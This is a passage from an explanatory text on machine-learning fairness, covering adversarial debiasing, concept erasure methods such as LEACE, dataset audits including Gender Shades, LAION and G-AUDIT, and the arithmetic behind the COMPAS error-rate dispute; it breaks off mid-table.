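Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an artificial example. A coin flip assigns each person to group r = 0 or r = 1. Each person has a hidden quality v, which averages 0 in one group and 1 in the other. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of v. The label is positive if a separate noisy measurement of v is above zero.

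Standard training produces roughly this model, where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability:

σ(0.7u + 0.7r)

Deleting r would not be enough, because u is a proxy for it. With an adversary that receives only the prediction, training produces:

σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The weight on r is now negative, and the model's output depends only on u − r. Because the measurement u has mean r, u − r has the same distribution in both groups.

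If two people both have u = 1, the original model gives 67% to the one in group 0 and 80% to the one in group 1. The corrected model gives them 77% and 65%, respectively. The corrected model achieves parity by treating people with identical measurements differently according to their group, which Kamiran and Calders had ruled out for legal reasons. If the model received only u, a formula of this kind would have to ignore u and give everyone the same score to satisfy demographic parity.

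### Error rates on census data

Zhang and colleagues ran a realistic test on Census Income, also known as Adult, the dataset on which Kamiran and Calders had tried to predict who earns more than $50,000. They used a simple logistic regression as the predictor and aimed for equalised odds between women and men.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
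| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between women and men are small enough to be chance. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

Among the 16,281 people in the test data, the corrected model wrongly marked 193 more women and 164 fewer men as high earners than the original model did. It also missed 222 more high-earning men. The original model had missed high-earning women at a higher rate than high-earning men, and the correction barely helped these women. The corrected model identified 327 of the 590, compared with 325 before. The false negative rates for women and men now match because the rate for men rose.

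The corrected model still does not satisfy demographic parity. It marks 11.8% of women and 21.9% of men as high earners, compared with 8.2% and 25.4% before the correction. The original model nearly satisfied predictive parity, but the corrected model does not satisfy it even approximately.

### What the proof assumes and how training behaves

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the predictor and the adversary both converge (their parameters settle), the adversary gains no advantage from the prediction. The proof assumes that the adversary's loss is convex in its own parameters (bowl-shaped, with no false minimum) and concave in the predictor's, and that some setting of the predictor gives everyone the same output. To conclude that the chosen criterion holds, they further assume that the adversary is as accurate as any model could be and still does no better than it would without the prediction.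 The guarantee is weaker when the adversary is less capable, since an adversary that can detect only linear relationships, for example, may leave other kinds in place.

"Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning" acknowledges that most uses of neural networks violate the convexity and concavity assumptions. Convergence was also difficult, even with logistic regression. Early attempts to train for equalised odds on the census data often got stuck at models closer to demographic parity. Gradually raising α and reducing the step size during training helped, but the paper still describes the method as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poorly chosen settings quickly make training diverge.

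### Leakage from internal features

A neural network converts its input into a list of numbers, its internal features, and computes the prediction from those. If the features contained no information about a person's group, every model that used them would satisfy demographic parity, including models that others build later. Erasing group information is therefore attractive to anyone who wants to share the features.

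Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training removes demographic information. They trained networks on tweets, for instance to predict whether a tweet had contained a happy or a sad emoji. One protected attribute was race, with dialect as a stand-in. They balanced the data so that a random guess about either the emoji or the race would be right half the time.

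Elazar and Goldberg found that a classifier could recover race from the features of a network trained without an adversary, with 64.5% accuracy. When they trained the network with an adversary attached to its features, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, about chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier on its features, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On 166,000 new tweets it reached 59.7%. Gender and age could also be recovered after adversarial training. One probable reason is that the features keep changing during training, so the adversary is always slightly out of date, while a later classifier can fit fixed features.

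They tried making the adversary larger, giving it more weight and using several adversaries at once. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy fell to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn its main task. No setting removed all the information. Leakage was worse when race and emoji were correlated in the training data, as attributes and labels usually are in the datasets that people want to debias. In that case, the new classifier recovered race with 60.6% accuracy when the network had been trained with one adversary, and 58.6% with five.

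A classifier with 56% accuracy can infer little about any one person's race, and its accuracy does not mean that the network's own predictions differ by race. Anyone with the group labels can measure that difference directly. The danger is that a later model reusing the features can combine weak hints. Elazar and Goldberg advise never relying on the adversary's own score and instead checking with a separately trained classifier, preferably on new data.

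### Word embeddings

A word embedding assigns each word a vector, so that words used in similar ways lie close together. Differences between vectors often correspond to relationships. For example, the difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen". Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, showed that an embedding trained on Google News articles also contains the stereotype in their title. They warned that a search engine using such vectors could rank a male computer scientist's web page above an otherwise identical page with a woman's name.

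Their correction needs a list of word pairs that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", and a list of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse". The pairs define a gender direction g, a vector of length 1. For each neutral word w, the method removes the component along that direction:

w′ = w − (w · g) g

The method leaves words such as "queen" gendered, because gender is part of their definition. A further adjustment makes each neutral word equally close to the two words in each of several dozen gendered pairs.

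Bolukbasi and colleagues also described an indirect bias between gender-neutral words. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed about two thirds of that association to gender. Many other words that lean toward the same gender, such as "mathematician" and "geometry", are associated for legitimate reasons, and it is difficult to separate these associations from the biased ones.

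Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much indirect bias survives debiasing. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning neutral words and sorted them into two clusters with an algorithm that used only their similarity. The clusters matched the words' original gender lean for 99.9% of the words before debiasing and 92.5% afterwards. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words predicted the original gender lean of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy. On an embedding that other researchers had trained from scratch to be gender-neutral, the same test gave 96.5%.

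These tests used the most gendered words, but the result was similar for a general list of professions. The correlation between a profession's original gender lean and the number of male-leaning words around it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606. Gonen and Goldberg fear that a model for screening CVs could learn to favor men from such clusters without using any explicitly gendered word.

The projection does exactly what its definition of bias requires, since no neutral word has any component left along the gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg's objection is to the definition, because that direction indicates a word's gender associations without being their only source. (Zhang and colleagues used the same direction when they applied their adversary to word analogies. Before training with the adversary, the best answers to "he is to she as doctor is to" were "nurse" and "nanny". Afterwards they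 were "nurse" and "obstetrician".)

### Linear erasure with a proof

Erasure of group information can be proven for linear models, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results. *LEACE* (2023) proves that features are useless to every linear model for predicting a group if and only if all groups have the same mean feature vector. "Useless" means that no linear model achieves a lower average loss than giving everyone the same answer, for any convex loss, including the usual training losses.

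One half of the proof starts from the assumption that all the groups have the same mean. A linear model's average output for a group equals its output at the group's mean, so its average output is the same for every group. For a convex loss, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at that average output. Giving everyone that output therefore does at least as well as the model.

LEACE only has to make the group means equal. With two groups, it rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, deletes the component along the line joining the two group means, and reverses the rescaling. It computes this edit from a formula, so it needs no adversary and avoids unstable training. Of all linear edits that equalise the means, this one makes the smallest average squared change to the features.

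*LEACE* tests the method on short biographies, where a classifier predicts each person's profession from features produced by BERT, a language model. After erasure, linear classifiers could recover gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. However, refitting the classifier to the erased features raised accuracy to 78.1% and the gap to 0.158. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees equal average scores for women and men overall but not within each profession.

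It also doesn't cover nonlinear models. Suppose a single feature is −1 or 1 equally often for members of group A and always 0 for members of group B. Both means are 0, so the condition holds, but squaring the feature identifies every person's group. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can protect against all nonlinear models without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the features could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

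### Erasure against nonlinear models

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) still called the nonlinear case largely an open problem. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) made substantial progress on it in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce the statistical dependence between the features and the attribute. The measure of dependence it uses captures nonlinear relationships and reaches zero only when the two are independent. Where task labels are available, Obliviator also preserves the features' dependence on them.

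They tested Obliviator on the biographies and on tweets. They trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier to predict gender or race from the features after erasure, and reported the accuracy of the best one. With BERT fine-tuned on the task, the best earlier methods left accuracy 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. With unmodified BERT, they left it 8 to 12 points above. Obliviator reduced it to chance in both settings.

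The loss in task accuracy was small for the tweets when Obliviator could use the task labels, and larger when it couldn't. Accuracy fell less with features from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than with BERT's, apparently because the larger model's features already kept gender and profession more separate. The loss grew when the researchers skewed the sample so that most of the positive examples came from one group and most of the negative ones from the other. A skewed sample overstates the link between attribute and task, so the method removes more than it should. This is a problem for debiasing, because such a skew may be the fault that someone wants to correct.

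If several different classifiers can predict the attribute only at chance, that is strong evidence that the information has been removed, but not proof, as Elazar and Goldberg's experiment showed for a single adversary. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves guarantees against nonlinear models, but they apply only if the features are independent of the attribute, and training on a finite sample may not achieve that independence.

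### The error that demographic parity forces

Even perfect erasure would have a price, because predictions from the erased features would satisfy demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a lower limit on the errors of any such predictor. Write p₀ and p₁ for the two groups' base rates, e₀ and e₁ for their error rates, and q for the rate of positive predictions, which demographic parity makes the same in both. Then:

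|p₀ − q| ≤ e₀ and |q − p₁| ≤ e₁

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p₀ − q| + |q − p₁| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

The first line holds because a group's share of positive predictions can differ from its share of positive labels only if some members' predictions differ from their labels. The second follows from adding the two inequalities, because the distances from p₀ to q and from q to p₁ add up to at least the distance from p₀ to p₁. So the two groups' error rates add up to at least the gap in base rates, and at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more.

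In the earlier example, where a firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the limit is 20 percentage points. Both corrections described there reach it exactly. Rejecting ten more men and accepting ten more women gives each group an error rate of 10%, while accepting 20 more women gives error rates of 0% for men and 20% for women. These count as errors only when compared with the firm's own decisions.

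On Census Income, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have the positive label in Zhao and Gordon's version of the data, so the error rates must add up to at least 19.7 points. (In Zhang and colleagues' test data the gap is 19.1 points.) If parity holds only approximately, the limit falls by the size of the remaining gap in positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon trained a neural network on these data with increasing weight on the adversary:

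| Weight on adversary | Overall error | Sum of the groups' error rates | Gap in positive predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The sums are well above the limit throughout because the network made many errors even without an adversary. The gap first fell from 18.9 to 3.2 while overall error rose by only 0.9 points. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then narrowed the gap by only another 0.4 and added 3.5 points of error. The limit constrains accurate models most, since a model with no errors would have to start making some to narrow the gap.

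### Erasing within each outcome

Equalised odds avoids this limit because a perfect predictor satisfies it. The corresponding kind of erasure removes only what the features reveal about the attribute among people with the same true label. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without.

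He and colleagues prove that no useful linear score can satisfy both versions. Suppose a score averages s₁ for images with a collapsed lung and s₀ for the others, whether or not a tube is present. Then its average is 0.88s₁ + 0.12s₀ for images with a tube and 0.11s₁ + 0.89s₀ for images without, a difference of 0.77(s₁ − s₀). LEACE forces this difference to zero, so s₁ must equal s₀, and the average score is the same with or without a collapsed lung. A score that remains useful after LEACE must therefore have different averages for images with and without a tube within at least one diagnosis.

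The experiment measured how LEACE affected both privacy and diagnosis. Each model's score is how often it rates a random positive image above a random negative one, so 50% is chance. After LEACE, a linear model looking for tubes scored exactly 50% on the data used to fit the eraser. But among new images with the same diagnosis, the better of a linear and a nonlinear model still scored 77%, compared with 87% before erasure. The linear model for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 91% to 73%, and it became worse at detecting the condition in patients with a tube than in those without one.

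He and colleagues then changed the eraser to equalise the means within each diagnosis. Detection of collapsed lungs recovered to 87%, and among images with the same diagnosis, tubes were no easier to identify than after LEACE. Across all images, tubes were easier to identify than after LEACE, at 86% against 80%, because a visible collapsed lung makes a tube likely. Whether that counts as leakage depends on whether people who are allowed to learn the diagnosis are also allowed to draw conclusions from it.

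The benefit appeared only where the attribute and the task were strongly associated. On 85 pairs of attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, the modified eraser made little difference for most pairs, and nonlinear models easily recovered the attribute after either method. The modified eraser also requires attribute and task labels for every record it learns from, and enough records for each combination of the two. In the hospital's data, for example, only 170 images showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

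## Auditing a dataset: what an audit can and cannot find

The methods described so far start from an attribute that someone has already named. In practice, an audit is a set of separate measurements, each of which requires the auditor to have some information beforehand, so it cannot simply reveal what to correct.

| Measurement | What the auditor learns | What the auditor needs first |
|---|---|---|
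| Documentation | How people collected and labelled the data | A list of questions, and someone who knows the answers |
| Counts | Each group's share of the records | Group labels, and a population to compare with |
| Label checks | How often annotators disagree with the recorded labels or each other | A second set of judgements |
| Association tests | How well an attribute predicts the label | The attribute's value for each record |
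| Error rates on slices | Where a model fails most often | A trained model, a choice of slices and trusted test labels |
| Shortcut tests | Whether a model could detect an attribute and use it to guess the label | The attribute's value for each record, and the labels |

### Documents, counts and labels

In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard list of questions, much as electronic components come with datasheets. The questions include why the dataset exists, how its makers collected and labelled the records, and what it should be used for. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), which describes a set of photographs from Sony, first answers the question of why the dataset was created.

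Documentation is the only item in the table that can add facts from outside the data. A datasheet for the hiring data discussed earlier might show that managers had ignored the results of a skills test, which would help distinguish between the two histories behind the same 200 rows. But a datasheet contains only what its writers knew and thought worth mentioning.

An audit can count the examples from each group, but a group's share of the dataset is too high or too low only relative to some reference. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* points out that finding bias in a whole test dataset requires a good estimate of the population of images it should represent. An auditor who wants a dataset to match a hospital's patients and one who wants equal numbers from every group can reach different conclusions from the same counts.

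An auditor can check labels by asking a second person to relabel some of the records. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two annotators always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Low agreement suggests that the label is vague or the work was careless. High agreement is less informative, because two managers with the same prejudice may label job applicants the same way.

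### Error rates by group

The best-known audit of error rates is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph of the face. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and by lighter or darker skin. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Separate error rates for women and for people with darker skin would have understated the problem, because the products did worst on darker-skinned women.

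A follow-up audit in 2019 found that the three companies had since cut their error rates for darker-skinned women to between 1.5% and 17%. IBM left the market for general-purpose facial recognition in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender-guessing feature. The original audit led to corrections because it tested against a specific standard, that error rates should not differ between four named groups.

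Researchers have also changed how they build test sets. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes Sony's FHIBE, which contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured agreed to this use, were paid and can withdraw their images. They reported their own pronouns, age and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from their faces. The paper compares FHIBE with 27 other datasets used to test fairness. Most of these were scraped from the internet, only four mentioned consent, and seven had been withdrawn by their creators.

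FHIBE is for testing models, so it exposes faults in training data only through the errors those faults cause. Xiang and colleagues used it to test models for eight tasks, including detecting faces and estimating body poses, and general-purpose models that answer questions about images. They confirmed several known biases and found new ones, including worse performance for older people.

Age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone together divide FHIBE into 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model fails on one in ten images of some group, nine independent images will show no failures about 39% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, since several of the nine may show the same person. Detailed annotation lets an auditor define narrow groups, but most of them have too few images to test reliably, and testing so many groups also produces false alarms.

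Having too few images per group is a problem only for audits that compare groups, and many do not. Asia Research News' *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* reports on a 2026 review of 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 77 of the studies, covering 52 of the 252 products, gave demographic details and analysed subgroups.

### Auditing images and captions from the web

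LAION-400M is a public dataset of about 400 million images, each paired with text from the web page where it appeared. Developers have used it to train models that match images with text or generate images. Birhane and Prabhu (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, reported that it contained pornography, depictions of rape, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. They did not need elaborate statistics to find this material, and few people would defend training a model on it.

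An auditor has to define such content before measuring how common it is. In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from its successor LAION-2B-en, which has about two billion pairs. They used a program trained to detect misogyny and racism to score each caption on whether it was hateful, targeted at particular people, or aggressive, and counted a caption if any of the three scores exceeded 0.5. They counted 0.298% of the captions sampled from the smaller dataset and 0.344% of those from the larger one, and the margins of error did not overlap.

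Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but their comparison of LAION-400M with the larger LAION-2B-en does not isolate the effect of size. The makers of LAION-2B-en had also relaxed the filter that checks whether image and caption match, which Birhane and colleagues mention as a possible cause. The comparison does show that auditing a smaller dataset is a poor substitute for auditing a larger one. Extrapolating from LAION-400M would have predicted at most 7.1 million hateful captions in LAION-2B-en, but a sample from LAION-2B-en implied at least 7.9 million.

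The rates also depend on what the detector counts as hateful. One caption said that Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants while tax rises destroyed American jobs. It scored 0.902 for hatefulness, though some readers would call it ordinary partisan politics. Birhane and colleagues note that nobody had studied how the detector handles different varieties of English, which matters because other researchers had found classifiers that flag tweets in African-American English as abusive more often than other tweets. They recommend publishing the raw scores with a dataset so that each user can choose a suitable threshold.

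*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines who appears in the dataset's pictures. LAION-400M has no group labels, so the researchers created them. A detection program drew boxes around people, and the researchers discarded boxes too small to judge, which left about 200 million. Three AI models then labelled samples of the boxes by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. The researchers trained classifiers mainly on the cases where all three models agreed, and used them to label every remaining box.

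With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues found that men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related or negative content more often than expected. They also tested whether such patterns carry over into two kinds of model trained on the data: CLIP, which matches images with text, and Stable Diffusion, which generates images. In both, they could predict 60–70% of the gender bias from how often each gender appeared in images whose text mentioned a given category of people. This is evidence that counts of training data can forecast a model's behaviour, but it does not show what the counts should have been.

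### When nobody recorded the group

If a dataset doesn't record ethnicity, an auditor can ask people for theirs, guess it, or not check for ethnic bias. Asking gives the best answers, but nobody can ask everyone in a web-scale collection. Xiang and colleagues warn that guessing from images can entrench stereotypes, distress the people it misdescribes and invalidate later results. They also list "nothing—simply to not check for bias" as one of practitioners' real options.

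The accuracy of these guesses is hard to establish. Girrbach and colleagues' classifier for race and ethnicity was right on 87.4% of its test images, but three models had already agreed on those images, so they were probably easier than average. Two people then labelled a separate set of 648 images. The classifier's agreement with them had an average kappa of 0.638, and their agreement with each other was only 0.654. The classifier therefore does about as well as a second person looking at the picture, but neither comparison tests whether its labels match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

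The classifier never confused male with female on these images. However, it sometimes used cues such as clothing to assign a gender to people whose bodies were mostly hidden, where human annotators chose "unclear". If an auditor uses these labels to measure which clothes go with which gender, part of the measured association will come from the classifier's use of clothing to assign gender.

The effect of wrong labels depends on which records they affect. Suppose that two groups are the same size, their true rates of positive outcomes are r₁ and r₂, and a share e of each group carries the other group's label, regardless of outcome. The records labelled as the first group then have the rate (1 − e)r₁ + e·r₂, and those labelled as the second have (1 − e)r₂ + e·r₁. Subtracting gives:

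measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

In the hiring example, where a firm hired 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, an error rate of 10% would shrink the measured gap from 20 points to 16. Random errors of this kind make a disparity look smaller than it is.

Labeling errors related to the outcome can make the measured gap too large or too small. If a program mislabels ten of the hired women as men and labels everyone else correctly, the apparent hiring rates are 60 of 110 men and 20 of 90 women, a gap of 32 points. If it mislabels ten of the hired men as women instead, the rates are 40 of 90 men and 40 of 110 women, a gap of 8 points. In both cases 95% of the labels are correct, and the auditor can't tell which case applies without the true labels for at least some records.

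Some attributes leave too little trace in the data to guess. A photograph seldom reveals someone's religion or social class, so an audit that relies on photographs will find no disparity between religious groups or classes, even if one exists.

### Shortcuts in medical data

A shortcut is a spurious feature that a model can exploit because it is easy to detect. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) gives the example of skin cancer images from two clinics, one that treated mostly high-risk patients and a general practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one clinic regularly laid a ruler beside the lesion to track its growth. A model could learn that a ruler or a certain image quality means cancer, and then fail on a picture taken with a phone.

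Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, developed a tool called G-AUDIT to find such risks before anyone trains a model. G-AUDIT appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes its two measurements.

The first, utility, is how much an attribute A reveals about the label Y:

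MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a measure of how uncertain it is, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. If half of all lesions are malignant, H(Y) is 1 bit. Suppose that two clinics supply equal numbers of images, and 80% of one clinic's lesions are malignant but only 20% of the other's. Knowing the clinic then leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so its utility is 0.28 bits. If both clinics had the same rate, the utility would be zero. (G-AUDIT also adjusts the figure for chance and the number of categories.)

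An attribute with high utility is harmless if a model can't detect it. G-AUDIT's second measurement is therefore detectability. It trains a separate model to predict the attribute from the images, text or table that the medical model would receive, then calculates how much the predictions reveal about the true values. Each record's prediction comes from a model that was not trained on that record.

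Cancer changes how an image looks, so if cancer rates differ between clinics, a model could guess the clinic just by recognising cancer, even if the image contains no trace of the clinic itself. G-AUDIT therefore trains separate models to guess the clinic from malignant and benign images. But when the inputs cause the outcome, as a patient's condition causes death, splitting the records by outcome would create false associations. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated in general. G-AUDIT does not split the data for such tasks, so the user has to specify whether the inputs cause the outcome or the reverse.

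Drenkow and colleagues first tried the tool on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, with seven attributes:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

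The three largest risks are properties of the files, so an audit restricted to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Height and width are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The guessing models could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to the same dimensions.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour does not predict malignancy in these images. A dataset with hardly any dark skin could produce the same figure, and a model trained on it could still miss cancers in dark-skinned patients. The audit also left out every image with a missing attribute value, so it describes only the patients with complete records.

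The second test used 5,201 passages from medical records, in which annotators had marked stigmatising language, such as phrases implying that a patient was not believed. For two of the three kinds of stigma, the clinical specialty predicted the label better than the patient's race or sex did. A model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

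The third dataset described 34,386 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict who would die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an absent temperature reading. Others were treatments, such as ventilation or dopamine. Drenkow and colleagues compared each attribute's detectability with how well it could be recovered from the internal features of a model trained to predict death. The rank correlations ranged from 0.75 to 0.92 across six types of guessing model. This supports using detectability to predict which attributes a model will encode, although a model can encode an attribute without using it.

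To estimate how much harm an attribute of a given utility could do, the researchers planted an artificial one, such as a watermark, and varied how closely it followed the label. They trained models on these data and tested them on data where the watermark always pointed to the wrong answer. At the utilities measured for real attributes, AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, often fell by more than 0.2. The test was deliberately a worst case, since real attributes are harder to detect and their relationship to the label seldom reverses completely.

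G-AUDIT tests only attributes that someone has listed and recorded, although reports describe it as detecting hidden bias. It tested seven attributes for the skin images, three for the medical records and a few dozen for the intensive care data. Rulers, the example in the press coverage, were not among the seven. *Data AUDIT* (2023), a forerunner of the tool, ranked rulers third in concern in another skin dataset, behind image source and skin type.

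### Biased wording

UnBias-Plus is a free tool that checks everyday writing and AI training data for biased language, and its users don't have to list what to look for. The Vector Institute (2026), a Canadian non-profit research organisation, released it in June 2026. The tool highlights phrases, explains what is wrong with each, suggests replacements and returns a neutral version of the whole text. According to the launch announcement, it covers race, gender, age and political framing. It works only in English and does not check facts.

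The tool has a built-in list of biases. The Vector Institute's *FAQ* names categories such as loaded language, sweeping generalisations, dehumanising descriptions and sensationalism. The underlying language model learned these from news articles in which experts had marked biased phrases and people had written neutral alternatives. Users who don't specify which biases to look for therefore rely on the annotators' judgement of what counts as biased.

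*UnBias-Plus* (Radwan, ElKady and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a model that flags and rewrites biased text. The test used 350 samples of news text, half of which human experts had labelled as biased. As scored by another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, the larger version removed 60.6% of the bias and the smaller one 57.5%. The smaller version flagged 85% of the words that the experts had marked, against 71% for the larger one, but it also raised more false alarms. On a Vector Institute leaderboard, six of ten versions, including this smaller one, labelled unbiased articles as biased more than half the time. A developer who cleaned a training corpus with one of those six would rewrite a lot of text that the experts considered neutral.

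Even experts do not agree on what is neutral. The launch announcement suggests replacing "noncompliant patient refused medication" with "patient declined medication". But the experts behind the medical-records dataset had listed "declined" as a possible sign of bias against a patient.

Rewriting also doesn't fix unfairness that lies in a difference between groups. For example, doctors might write "noncompliant" more often about Black patients than about white patients who behave the same way. UnBias-Plus examines one text at a time, so finding that difference would take an association test and a record of each patient's race. Radwan and colleagues call their tool an assistant for reviewing bias and say that it should not be the final authority on fairness.

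### From a pattern to a fault

Auditing can correct people's guesses about where to look for bias. Hardly anyone would have suspected image height first, and *Gender Shades* made public a disparity that could not be seen in the companies' overall accuracy figures. The hopeful view is right to the extent that an audit can help identify the attribute, which is the first part of a specified bias.

An audit is much less help in deciding which associations the data should contain. An association test on the hiring data would show the same 20-point gap whether the managers were prejudiced or accurate. In the example from the pathology recommendations, the type of slide scanner should be unrelated to a patient's age, but the diagnosis may well vary with age. A statistical test would report both associations in the same terms, so judging them depends heavily on knowledge of the subject.

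Drenkow and colleagues leave it to experts to decide which results are flaws, because a medically relevant attribute can have high utility and high detectability and still be exactly what a model ought to use. *Data AUDIT* left age, sex and the lesion's position out of its ranking of concerns because these matter clinically. That was reasonable, but it was the researchers' judgment and not a result of the audit's measurements. The decision would be harder for a ventilator in the intensive-care data, because being on one reflects both how ill a patient is and how a particular hospital treats its patients.

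One kind of audit can detect a possible bias before anyone names an attribute to check. *Systematic auditing is essential to debiasing machine learning in biology* describes such an audit for models that predict which proteins interact. The auditor compares a model's performance on held-out data from the original dataset with its performance on an independent dataset. A large drop suggests that the model has learned something peculiar to the original data. The drop does not identify the cause, so the researchers form hypotheses, change the data or the model to test each one, and check whether performance changes as predicted.

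This still depends on which data count as trustworthy, the fourth part of a specified bias. A hiring model trained on one firm's decisions could be tested on another's, but if managers at both firms undervalued women in the same way, the model's accuracy would not drop and the test would not reveal the bias.

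## Why fairness criteria conflict

Someone who has named an attribute and its groups must still choose which fairness criteria should hold between the groups, because in most real data the criteria defined earlier cannot all hold at once. A dispute over a program that American courts use made this conflict widely known.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial program that gives criminal defendants a score from 1 to 10 for how likely they are to reoffend. Judges consult it when they decide, for instance, whether to release someone before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with records of new arrests. It treated a score of 5 or more as "high risk" and a new arrest as reoffending. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, reproduces the main results:

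| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS marked high risk (false positive rate) | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of those who reoffended whom COMPAS marked low risk (false negative rate) | 28.0% | 47.7% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, although race is not one of its inputs. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the program satisfied predictive parity, because the defendants it labeled high-risk reoffended about equally often whatever their race. Other researchers found that COMPAS was also calibrated, meaning Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate.

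In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) checked the records of 6,150 defendants and confirmed both sides' findings. Some critics had objected that ProPublica set the cutoff for "high risk" too low, but the error rates also differed at the higher cutoff they preferred.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that the maxim "treat like cases alike" supports both sides, so it doesn't settle the conflict. If people count as alike when they have the same risk score, they should reoffend equally often. If they count as alike when they later behave the same way, the program should be equally likely to mark them high risk.

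### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova showed that arithmetic connects the two findings. A group's base rate, p, is here the share of its members who reoffend. Positive predictive value (PPV), which predictive parity equalises, is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program correctly marks pN(1 − FNR) of them as high risk. For each correct mark there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Dividing the number of mistaken marks by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives:

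FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and false negative rate, their false positive rates must differ. This follows from the definitions alone, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction.

In the Broward County data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Suppose that a program has a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups. For 1,000 defendants from each group, the numbers are:

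| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Correctly marked high risk (65% of those who reoffend) | 332 | 254 |
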